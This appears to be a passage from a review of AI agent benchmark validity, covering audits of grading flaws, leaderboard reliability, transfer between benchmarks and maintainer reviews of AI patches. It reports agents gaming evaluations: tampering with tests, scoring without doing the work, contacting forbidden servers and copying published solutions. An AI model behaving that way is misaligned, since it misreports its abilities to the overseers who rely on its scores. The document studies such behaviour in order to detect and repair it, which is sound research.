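The counts of seven make the problems look more uniform than they are, because any missed item counts as a flaw, however small its effect. MLE-bench is one of the seven with flaws in task validity only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. The percentages are also hard to compare, because the number of applicable items varies. SWE-bench Verified scored 50% on outcome validity by satisfying one of two applicable items, and τ-bench scored 50% by satisfying four of eight.

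Some of the scoring is also debatable. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for task validity partly because each task came from a real issue with a working fix. But a working fix only shows that someone who knew all the requirements could solve the task, and OpenAI later found many tasks whose tests required details that the issue didn't mention. WebArena lost a point on one item even though the assessors' stated reason was that they had found no vulnerabilities.

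### "Up to 100% in relative terms"

Zhu and colleagues say that such flaws can distort estimates of agents' performance by "up to 100% in relative terms", which makes sense if the error is measured as a share of the reported score. If an agent scores 60% but deserves 45%, the absolute error is 15 percentage points and the relative error is 25%. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by tampering with the tests, without completing any tasks, which would be a relative error of 100%.

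The 100% figure and the do-nothing agent's 38% on τ-bench are therefore worst cases, produced by agents designed to exploit the flaws. Companies' published scores were not necessarily wrong by that much. The results for KernelBench and OSWorld are better evidence of actual errors, because Zhu and colleagues retested programs that a model had already written for KernelBench and measured how much OSWorld's broken tasks lowered a working agent's score.

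### Which faults have been repaired

Some of the same researchers had built CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark, and they used the checklist to repair it. They report that the repair reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe the two main repairs in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. For one kind of database attack, the agent now has to extract particular data, where previously a command in the log was enough. This lowered success rates by up to 32.5%, which is apparently the source of the 33% figure. The other repair concerned attacks in which the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The researchers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing one of the harder tasks. The agent had been contacting the server itself, and blocking this lowered success rates by up to 10%. Both figures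 are maximums, so the average drops were probably smaller.

Progress on fixing the other benchmarks is uneven. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the project's code repository, has a patch that stops τ-bench from rewarding an agent that does nothing and another that fixes OSWorld's 13 broken browser tasks. These patches help only if evaluators apply them. The repository also suggests a fix for SWE-Lancer. OpenAI updated that benchmark in July 2025, but the only change noted in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is that the tasks no longer need internet access. The repository shows how to reproduce WebArena's grading faults, including those of its lenient model judge, but has no fix for them.

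Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that KernelBench's designers repaired many weak tasks. They also added a way to test programs on a wider range of random values, which is off by default. It varies only the values, so it doesn't answer Zhu and colleagues' main complaint. The lab also advises comparing a program's speed with the hardware's maximum. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in the example. Any program that appears to finish in under 0.138 milliseconds can't have done the work. This check catches unanticipated cheating, but only if the result is impossibly fast. The lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it patches the known ones.

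### HackDetect's three steps

Shao and colleagues start from the principle that a score is evidence of an ability only if the agent needed that ability to earn it. To show that a shortcut undermined a score, they try to establish that

1. the benchmark made a shortcut available,
2. the agent used it, and
3. the resulting score overstates the ability being tested.

HackDetect first picks out suspicious events in a trajectory, such as the agent opening a private file. A judge model, GPT-5.5, then examines each event along with the task's rules, the submitted work and the grading record. The judge must cite evidence for each step, and software checks that the cited events and files exist.

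Separating the steps prevents some false accusations. If an agent opens a file of hidden answers but doesn't use them, or copies them but gets no credit for them, its score isn't misleading. However, a score can be misleading even if the agent never used a shortcut. On WildClawBench, an agent asked to summarise a book chapter read it but submitted nothing, and the grader gave it full marks. Shao and colleagues count this as a failure of the benchmark, although the second step is missing.

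### A sorting network from the literature

One of their clearest examples comes from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. The task is to find a sorting network for 16 numbers that uses as few comparators as possible. A sorting network puts numbers in order using a fixed series of comparators, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three comparators can sort three numbers by comparing the first and second positions, then the second and third, then the first and second again. The same neighbour-by-neighbour method needs 120 comparators to sort 16 numbers.

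The task's metadata lists a known optimum of 60 comparators, and the network that achieves it is public, so an agent could submit it without searching. The agent submitted that network, and its trajectory contains no search for one. The grader gave it the full score of 1.0, which was meant to reward the search.

The grader correctly marked the network as working, and the published network would satisfy an engineer who needed one. The score is misleading only as evidence that the agent can discover such networks. Shao and colleagues recommend testing this ability with a new or unpublished problem.

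They measure the effect of a shortcut with the gap

*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(without it)

where both scores are for the same task. For the sorting network, the score with the shortcut is 1.0. If the agent had scored 0.4 without the published solution, *G* would be 0.6. But Shao and colleagues have no such score for this task, so they can't calculate *G*. They can only say that the full score was misleading.

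### Two figures of 67% that count different things

HackDetect's rates were highest on Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks (331 of 494 runs, 67.0%), and on AutoLab (24 of 36, 66.7%). No other group of runs exceeded 21.7%, and five groups had no positive cases.

On Frontier Science, agents mostly found the paper behind a task and copied its solution. The 494 runs are only those that passed, out of 960 attempts, so the overall pass rate was 51%. Counting only unflagged passes, it would be 17%, though some of the flagged agents might have solved the task unaided. GPT-5.5 passed 59% of its attempts and Kimi K2.6 passed 44%. With only unflagged passes counted, those rates fall to about 21% and 13%, and GPT-5.5's lead shrinks from 15 points to 7.

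AutoLab's 24 cases are tasks with an available shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. In one, the agent has to write a fast sorting program. The timed trials reuse the same input, so an agent could save its answer from the first trial, but this agent wrote a genuine sorting program. Shao and colleagues present the AutoLab figure in their abstract as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but it is not the share of tasks on which the agent cheated.

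The lower figures also don't estimate how common shortcuts are on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and two other benchmarks, because the researchers audited only runs on them that already looked suspicious. Four of the five groups with no cases came from internal test suites that apparently belong to Tencent, where several of the researchers work. Private tasks may well have fewer shortcuts, because their solutions aren't online, but outsiders can't check this.

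### How far to trust the detector

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. It flagged 31 runs, and 29 of them were real cases of copying, a precision of 0.94. People had found 38 cases, so its recall was 0.76. The sample is small, so the 95% ranges are wide, at about 0.79 to 0.98 for precision and 0.61 to 0.87 for recall. HackDetect missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, which suggests that the 67% figure for Frontier Science is more likely too low than too high.

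HackDetect's precision might be lower on other benchmarks, because copying was so common in this sample. HackDetect wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. At that false-alarm rate, about four in five flags would be wrong on a benchmark where only 5% of runs used a shortcut. The false-alarm rate must be lower on some benchmarks, since HackDetect flagged none of the 300 runs in one group. It also agreed with all 21 human labels on MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark. But Shao and colleagues report no similar check for the coding benchmarks, and they found only a handful of cases in each.

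Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the trajectories outside Frontier Science, and another model might look for shortcuts more or less often. GPT-5.5 also judged its own Frontier Science runs.

The gaps need the most caution. Shao and colleagues report score inflation of 0.45 to 1.00, but this range comes from five cases.

| Case | Where it came from | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an empty submission | A WildClawBench run | 1.00 |
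| A loophole in the grading | EdgeBench's designers | 0.86 |
| Feedback that gave away the targets | EdgeBench's designers | 0.84 |
| Data that listed causes before their effects | A test built by Shao and colleagues | 0.62 |
| Copying from the source paper | Frontier Science runs | 0.45 |

Only the WildClawBench and Frontier Science cases come from the audited trajectories. The Frontier Science gap is between runs that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the rest, which averaged 0.403. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how long the agent kept searching.

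The researchers could calculate *G* only where they had a suitable comparison, and they don't present it as an average. How much a benchmark's average score is inflated also depends on how many runs used a shortcut. HackDetect flagged 6 of 105 runs on WildClawBench, so even if all six had a gap of 1.00, the average score across all 105 would be inflated by less than 0.06.

### Different faults in the same benchmark

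SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in both audits, which found different faults in it. Zhu and colleagues criticised its tests, citing earlier work in which wrong patches passed on about 5% of the tasks. They gave it full marks for keeping the answers away from agents, because agents couldn't open the files in the test environment that contained them. HackDetect flagged 23 of 106 suspicious runs, all because the agent had relied on a public solution available outside that environment.

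HackDetect reported no cases of weak tests on SWE-bench Verified. It may be poorly suited to finding them, because when an agent writes a wrong patch in good faith and passes, its trajectory looks like that of any other passing agent. The checklist covers weak tests as well as faults that make agents fail unfairly, and it can reveal a flaw before any agent exploits it. But it can't establish how many published scores a flaw has affected, and it can miss flaws its writers didn't think to ask about.

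In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) automated part of the design review by using an agent to inspect individual tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks. These results can help decide which tasks to repair, but measuring the effect on scores still requires running the benchmarks.

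A clean result from HackDetect applies only to the runs it examined. The agent that wrote a genuine sorting program for AutoLab did not exploit the flaw in the timing test, but a more capable model might. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, scaffold or grader change. Designers can use the checklist before they release a benchmark, but anyone who publishes a new score also needs to examine the trajectories behind it.

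## Whether results carry over from one benchmark to another

A coding agent that scores two points higher than another on SWE-bench Verified may not do better on other work, even if every task is sound and every grade correct. The lead may be due to chance. It may also be real but disappear on another benchmark, or when the same model runs in a different scaffold. And if the developer raised the score by training the model on similar tasks, the training may have improved little else.

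### Neighbours on the SWE-bench leaderboard

SWE-bench's maintainers publish which tasks each submitted system solved, so Liu and colleagues could compare systems task by task. They used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the tasks that one system solved and the other didn't. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual one if both systems were equally likely to have solved each of these tasks.

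The top two systems on Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. They both solved 378 and both failed 86, so they disagreed on 36, with each solving 18 that the other failed. Across the 29 pairs of adjacent systems in the top thirty, the median gap is one task and the median number of disagreements is 61, so a typical split is 31 to 30. With 61 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points, for the probability of a lead that large or larger arising by chance to be below 5%. The lowest probability for any of the 29 pairs was 54.5%.

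The thirty systems aren't all equally good, since the best solved 79.2% of the tasks and the last 70.4%. Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs and found that 194 differed significantly at the 5% level, and 41 still did after a correction for multiple comparisons. They recommend publishing tiers instead of ranks. Their main rule puts the top thirty into three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 systems, but with the correction there are only two.

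The leaders are hard to separate because they mostly solve the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 help rank them. Dropping the other 336 would spread the scores out but wouldn't make the ranking any more certain, because the paired test already ignores them. Adding more tasks of the same kind would be too expensive, since Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000.

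The same test works well where systems differ more. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and submissions scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 adjacent pairs.

These results cover submissions from 2023 to 2025, with one run each, so the test leaves out variation between runs of the same system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that this variation could shift a score on Verified by several points. Accounting for it would make the ranks even less certain.

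### One model in nine scaffolds

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the Verified leaderboard in nine scaffolds. It solved 168 tasks in the worst and 317 in the best, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. By comparison, the top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. Among models that appear in at least two scaffolds, the median difference between best and worst was 15.6 points.

These differences reflect when teams submitted and how much work they put in, as well as the scaffold's design. Three submissions that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold from the software company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so a scaffold can change a great deal between submissions while keeping the same name.

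Liu and colleagues found that the best scaffold depends on the model. Of two scaffolds, EPAM's and Agentless, one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. An evaluator therefore can't rank models by subtracting a fixed advantage for each scaffold from their scores.

The effect is also large for a newer model on Terminal-Bench. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, 62.9% in the benchmark team's scaffold and 79.8% in one called ForgeCode. Gorinova and colleagues work for Tessl, a company that builds software for coding agents, and have an interest in showing that such software matters, but the scores are public. The scores can't show how much of ForgeCode's lead would carry over to other tasks, because a team that tunes its scaffold to a benchmark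 may raise its score there without making the scaffold work better for its users.

### Nine benchmarks under common conditions

Leaderboards that accept outside submissions can't compare models fairly when every team uses its own setup. Researchers at Princeton University run the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which uses the same evaluation software to test agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The first release included 21,730 runs of nine models and cost about $40,000. In most comparisons, models were less accurate when set to reason for longer.

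Because evaluations are expensive, HAL usually runs each agent once per task and uses only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Ndzomga reports that evaluating one agent on HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, and that the most expensive evaluation on GAIA, the test of general assistants, cost $2,829.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses HAL's results to estimate how far a ranking reflects the models themselves. The data include nearly 30,000 runs of 54 models (the same model at two effort settings counts as two) in 13 scaffolds. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to know whether a pupil's grade would change with other questions or another marker. Here the models are the pupils, and the scaffolds are roughly like the markers.

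The method divides the variation in results into parts:

- *V*(model) is how much the models differ on average, across all tasks and scaffolds.
- *V*(model × task) is how much models differ in which tasks suit them.
- *V*(model × scaffold) is how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them.
- *V*(residual) is everything else, including luck in a single run.

With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

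*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*t* + *V*(model × scaffold)/*s* + *V*(residual)/(*ts*)]

Reliability ranges from 0 to 1, and its square root is the correlation between the models' measured and true abilities. Task difficulty and overall scaffold quality don't appear in the formula because they raise or lower every model's score equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 0.5 and 3.29. (The first three are invented, while the last is fixed by the scale on which Hardy and colleagues measure success.) With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.033), or 0.76. Other designs give these results:

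| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.90 |

Adding tasks hardly helps, because it reduces only the terms divided by *t*, which are already small. The 0.25 from having only two scaffolds stays the same however many tasks there are. Testing each model on 200 tasks in 2 scaffolds takes 400 runs, as does testing it on 50 tasks in 8 scaffolds, but the second design is much more reliable.

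An evaluator who wants to rank complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, also wants to measure differences between scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues therefore include these differences in the numerator of the reliability fraction. In the invented case, suppose also that the variance between scaffolds is 0.5 in overall quality and 2 in how well they suit particular tasks. The reliability of ranking systems on 50 tasks is then 0.93.

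In HAL's actual results, too, reliability across the nine benchmarks was higher for systems (0.935 to 0.994) than for models (0.148 to 0.841). An unlimited number of tasks would have raised the figures for models by no more than about 0.10. Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, had the lowest reliability for models, and unlimited tasks would have raised it only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two different scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The 95% range for Online-Mind2Web is very wide, from 0.004 to 0.577, because HAL used only two scaffolds there. These results suggest that the scaffold can change the order of models on Online-Mind2Web, but the estimate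 is too imprecise to show by how much.

A high reliability figure for systems applies to the whole group, from the weakest to the strongest, so two systems that are nearly tied may still be in the wrong order, as on SWE-bench Verified. The figure also depends on which models are included. If the same benchmark ranked only the five best models, *V*(model) would shrink and the reliability would fall, even with the same tasks.

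Finally, the method treats each grade as correct. HAL uses τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of them. Faulty tasks can produce a very stable ranking if the same agents fail them every time.

### Pooling benchmarks

A model may do unusually well on one benchmark because of its training data or because the format suits it. Adding more tasks from that benchmark would only measure this advantage more precisely, but the model probably won't have the same advantage on other benchmarks. Suppose differences in how well a benchmark suits each model are as large as differences in general ability. Then even a perfectly measured score on one benchmark would have a reliability of only 0.5 as a guide to general ability, while an average over nine benchmarks could reach 0.9.

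Hardy and colleagues project that, for HAL's data, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running everything in HAL.

This is good advice for someone who wants a general ranking, but a company that only needs an agent to answer airline customers would gain little from adding competition programming tests. The pooled ranking also depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models most clearly, especially in its designers' own scaffold. This is a little worrying, because repairs and a new scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench.

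Hardy and colleagues then checked whether HAL's ranking predicted the order of models on four benchmarks outside their analysis. They compared two versions of the ranking. One uses each model's plain average score on HAL. The other uses their statistical estimate of its ability, which adjusts for the tasks and scaffolds it happened to face. Before comparing HAL with SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, they removed HAL's own tasks from those families, since the overlap would have inflated the agreement. Their rank correlations convert to these shares of model pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%:

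| Outside benchmark | Models | Same order as HAL's plain average | Same order as the adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | 7 | 71% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 78% | 88% |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 67% | 93% |

The plain average and the adjusted one both predicted the outside rankings better than chance, and the adjusted one did better every time. The adjustment probably helps because only nine of the 54 models appear on every HAL benchmark, so a plain average can penalise a model for being tested on the harder ones.

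The samples of models are very small, though. Six models make only 15 pairs, so the improvement on τ²-bench from 67% to 93% amounts to four pairs. On all four benchmarks, the improvement's uncertainty range includes zero.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, shows that correlations from samples this small can be misleading. Among seven models, those that scored well on one of the benchmarks tended to score badly on another, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The SWE-bench Verified evidence, which covers 20 models, therefore deserves more weight than the other three rows.

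A larger comparison also suggests that broad rankings carry over. *Messier* (2026) pools results from many agent benchmarks and fits a Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between a model's ability and the task's difficulty. The resulting ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines a different mix of benchmarks. But the models vary a great deal in ability, so the two rankings can correlate this highly and still differ considerably on the top five.

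### Similar benchmarks with different winners

Two benchmarks meant to test the same skill can rank agents differently. GSO and SWE-fficiency both measure how well agents make existing software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared their official rankings of eight systems that had entered both. The two rankings put 9 of the 28 pairs of systems in a different order.

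Some of the differences in results between benchmarks come from how scores are calculated. The ten tasks on which an agent achieves the smallest speed-ups make up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its SWE-fficiency score, so an agent that does well on hundreds of tasks can drop in the rankings because of a few bad ones. Speed measurements can also be unreliable. When the reference solutions were run repeatedly on four types of cloud machine, only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks met the benchmark's own validity standard every time, compared with 411 of 498 for SWE-fficiency.

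The tasks may also differ in ways that their labels don't show. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares the reference solutions to 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks on three measures: how widely each change is spread through the project, how much code it adds compared with what it removes, and how important and complex the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mostly of bug fixes.

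Two of the benchmarks, FeatBench and FeatureBench, are described as tests of adding features. FeatBench uses only changes that modify existing functions, while FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code and has the agent restore what is missing. An agent could be good at one and mediocre at the other. Shayanfar and colleagues don't show that these differences change rankings. However, a team can apply the same measures to its own past changes to find the benchmark that most resembles its work.

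Simple coding tests are an even less certain guide to agent benchmarks. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' scores on such tests, before the models were trained to work as agents, with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished versions. The rank correlation was 0.830 for RepoBench, where a model completes code that depends on other files in the project, and −0.394 for HumanEval, where it writes short, self-contained functions. With only ten models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that HumanEval scores predict how well a model will work as an agent.

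Yu and colleagues got better predictions from agents' trajectories. They took successful runs by other models, found the step at which the tests first passed, and measured the probability the untrained model assigned to that step, given everything before it. On trajectories from DeepSWE, a separate coding benchmark, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.964 with later scores on SWE-bench Verified. Tests seem to predict results on an agent benchmark better when they more closely resemble an agent's work.

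### Ranks are easier to predict than scores

Ndzomga studied eight benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven from HAL. Across the eight, he could use a subset of a benchmark's tasks to predict agents' ranks on the full benchmark better than their scores. The difference was larger on Online-Mind2Web, where he could predict the ranks but not the scores.

For familiar scaffolds, the best method explained 90% of the variation in scores. For a scaffold that had played no part in choosing the tasks or fitting the predictions, it explained only 65%, but the rank correlation barely fell, from 0.95 to 0.92. This is possible because a new scaffold can change agents' scores without changing their order. If it raises every score by eight points, for example, predictions based on the old scaffold will all be eight points too low, but the ranking will still be right.

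Ndzomga therefore recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail help little in ranking them. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the rankings well, except on SciCode, which has only four tasks of medium difficulty.

His results are consistent with the finding that scaffolds can reverse the order of models. He predicts how complete systems will rank on a benchmark from their results on part of it. Hardy and colleagues ask whether a model would keep its rank in another scaffold, which is much harder to predict. His results also don't show that a ranking on Terminal-Bench would hold on GAIA.

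### Training on office work and testing on code

A more direct way to test transfer is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on another before and after. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) did this at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing, command lines and other office tools. None of the tasks was software engineering.

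In training, the model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. It then attempted the same 363 tasks and received a reward based on the share of each task's requirements that it met.

| Benchmark | Change in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 similar tasks not used in training | +17.5 | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | +9.6 | 22.2% | 31.8% |
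| SWE-bench Pro | +5.8 | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| τ²-bench | +5.3 | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL V4 | +3.5 | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | +2.8 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-bench Pro is the most interesting, because the training included no tasks of that kind. Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the published figures allow a rough check. The model solved about 150 of the 731 tasks before training and about 192 after. Even if it had solved entirely different tasks the second time, a gain of 42 would be too large to attribute to chance under the paired test. Chance could easily explain the gain on Terminal-Bench 2, which is only two or three tasks.

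The researchers compared the agent's trajectories on the same tasks before and after training. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of runs in which the agent ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average number of lines it added fell from 415.5 to 111.7, close to the size of the human-written solutions. The agent also spent less effort rereading information it had already seen.

Individual runs suggest that the trained model was better at keeping track of a task's requirements. One SWE-bench Pro task required a program to preserve certain control characters, but an outdated test still expected the old behaviour. When the test failed, the untrained model restored the old behaviour, while the trained model identified the test as outdated. The untrained model made a similar mistake in an office task that involved choosing university courses. It noted that only second-level courses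 were allowed, then picked a first-level one while fixing a different problem.

These changes are plausible reasons for the higher scores, but the experiment doesn't prove that they caused them. The agent ran tests in almost twice as many runs, but its success rate rose by less than six points. Much of the extra testing therefore made no difference to the result. The researchers also chose the four patterns of behaviour they describe after studying the trajectories, concentrating on tasks the model failed before training and passed afterwards.

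Part of the improvement may come from the agent stopping early less often. When the agent met fewer than half of a task's requirements, the reward still gave it up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. An agent that used to stop early could therefore score higher after this training without learning anything new about the work. This explanation seems quite likely for Toolathlon's office tasks, where the untrained model scored zero. It is weaker for SWE-bench Pro, where the untrained model was already producing long patches.

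Imitation is another possible explanation, and the researchers didn't test either stage of the training separately. Kimi K2.6 is a general-purpose model that can also write code. The smaller model may have learned habits from Kimi's office trajectories that Kimi uses in all its work, such as checking results before finishing. This would still be transfer from office work to code, but it would depend on having a stronger model to copy, and the 363 tasks might matter less than which model demonstrated them.

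Toolathlon is also less independent of the training than the other four benchmarks. The training tasks reused some of its tool software, and the researchers had looked at Toolathlon scores when they chose the models. None of its tasks or graders were used in training, but some of the 9.6-point gain may come from familiarity with the tools.

The experiment is a single training run, so it can't show how much the results would vary if Surge AI repeated it. A second and third pass through the same tasks made performance worse, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting.

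### Training that carried over poorly

Other studies have found much less transfer. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five simple environments, then tested them in all five. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
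|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered by searching) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the agent's score by about 41 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in other environments. Anyone who saw only the first figure would badly overestimate the agent's general improvement.

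The averages include some large gains and losses. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both involve writing good search queries and picking out relevant results. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on that list and did badly without it. Training on one benchmark can therefore lower scores on another by teaching an agent to depend on a feature the other lacks.

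Shibaev, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, found that gains from training on one kind of coding task can fail to carry over to others. They built tasks that involve editing, writing and completing code in Django, the web framework that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. Models trained on trajectories of SWE-bench-style bug fixing did not generally improve on these tasks or on LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems. Training on one of the Django tasks didn't help with the others either.

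For the models in this study, "better at the kind of bug fixing SWE-bench tests" would have been a more accurate description than "better at coding". This is a serious problem for a common way of announcing progress, in which a developer trains a model on thousands of bug fixes, reports a higher SWE-bench score and describes the model as better at coding.

Training on Surge AI's office tasks improved bug fixing, but training on bug fixing didn't improve other programming. This difference is harder to explain, though one possible reason is the variety of the training. Surge AI's tasks came from 27 categories and combined many tools, so a trick that worked with only one tool would have earned little reward. The models in the other two studies mostly practised one kind of task at a time.

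The choice of tests may matter just as much. All five outside benchmarks in the Surge AI experiment require tool use, and four of them consist largely or entirely of multi-step tasks, where it helps to keep track of the goal and check the result. LiveCodeBench's problems are short, so these habits have less chance to help. If this explanation is right, training can make a model a more careful agent without making it a better programmer, and a higher SWE-bench score could reflect either improvement.

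The studies also used different models, training methods and amounts of data, so comparing them can't settle the question. A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same number of tasks, some copies on a single category and others on many, and then test them all on the same unfamiliar benchmarks. It would also need several training runs of each kind, because a difference of three or four points between single runs could be due to chance.

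## Benchmark grades compared with developers' decisions

Results that hold across benchmarks may still not hold for users. A software project benefits from an agent's patch only if the maintainers merge it, and from an AI review tool's comment only if a developer acts on it. The evaluation group METR asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer et al., 2026) compared expert grading of AI review tools with what developers on GitHub did about the tools' comments.

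### A small comparison in 2025

In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the projects' own tests, which it could not see. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that applies another function to every element of an array. The code worked, but its tests and documentation were inadequate and its formatting broke the project's rules. METR estimated that a person would need 30 minutes to fix these problems. The average estimate for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each task.

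The reviewers' rejection of all 15 attempts is limited evidence of a gap between tests and reviewers, because only the four attempts that had passed the tests could reveal one. Even if reviewers accepted half of all such attempts, they would reject four in a row about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they did not maintain the projects. They compared the attempts with the original developers' changes to estimate repair times, but METR reported no grades for those changes, so it is unclear how many the same reviewers would have accepted.

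METR ran this comparison partly to explain why AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in an earlier experiment. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR had four software maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of them maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025), wrote the patches using the same scaffold. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

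METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. It also spread different models' attempts at the same issue over separate rounds of review, and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw an issue again. The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might recognise a human-written change that the project had already merged, or notice habits typical of AI-written code.

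The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, except that they could not run their projects' automatic checks. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook a lack of new tests. The request favoured the agents, because missing tests had been the most common fault in the passing attempts from 2025.

### Adjusting for disagreement among reviewers

Maintainers disagree about what is good enough to merge, so some rejections depend only on who does the review. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

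METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

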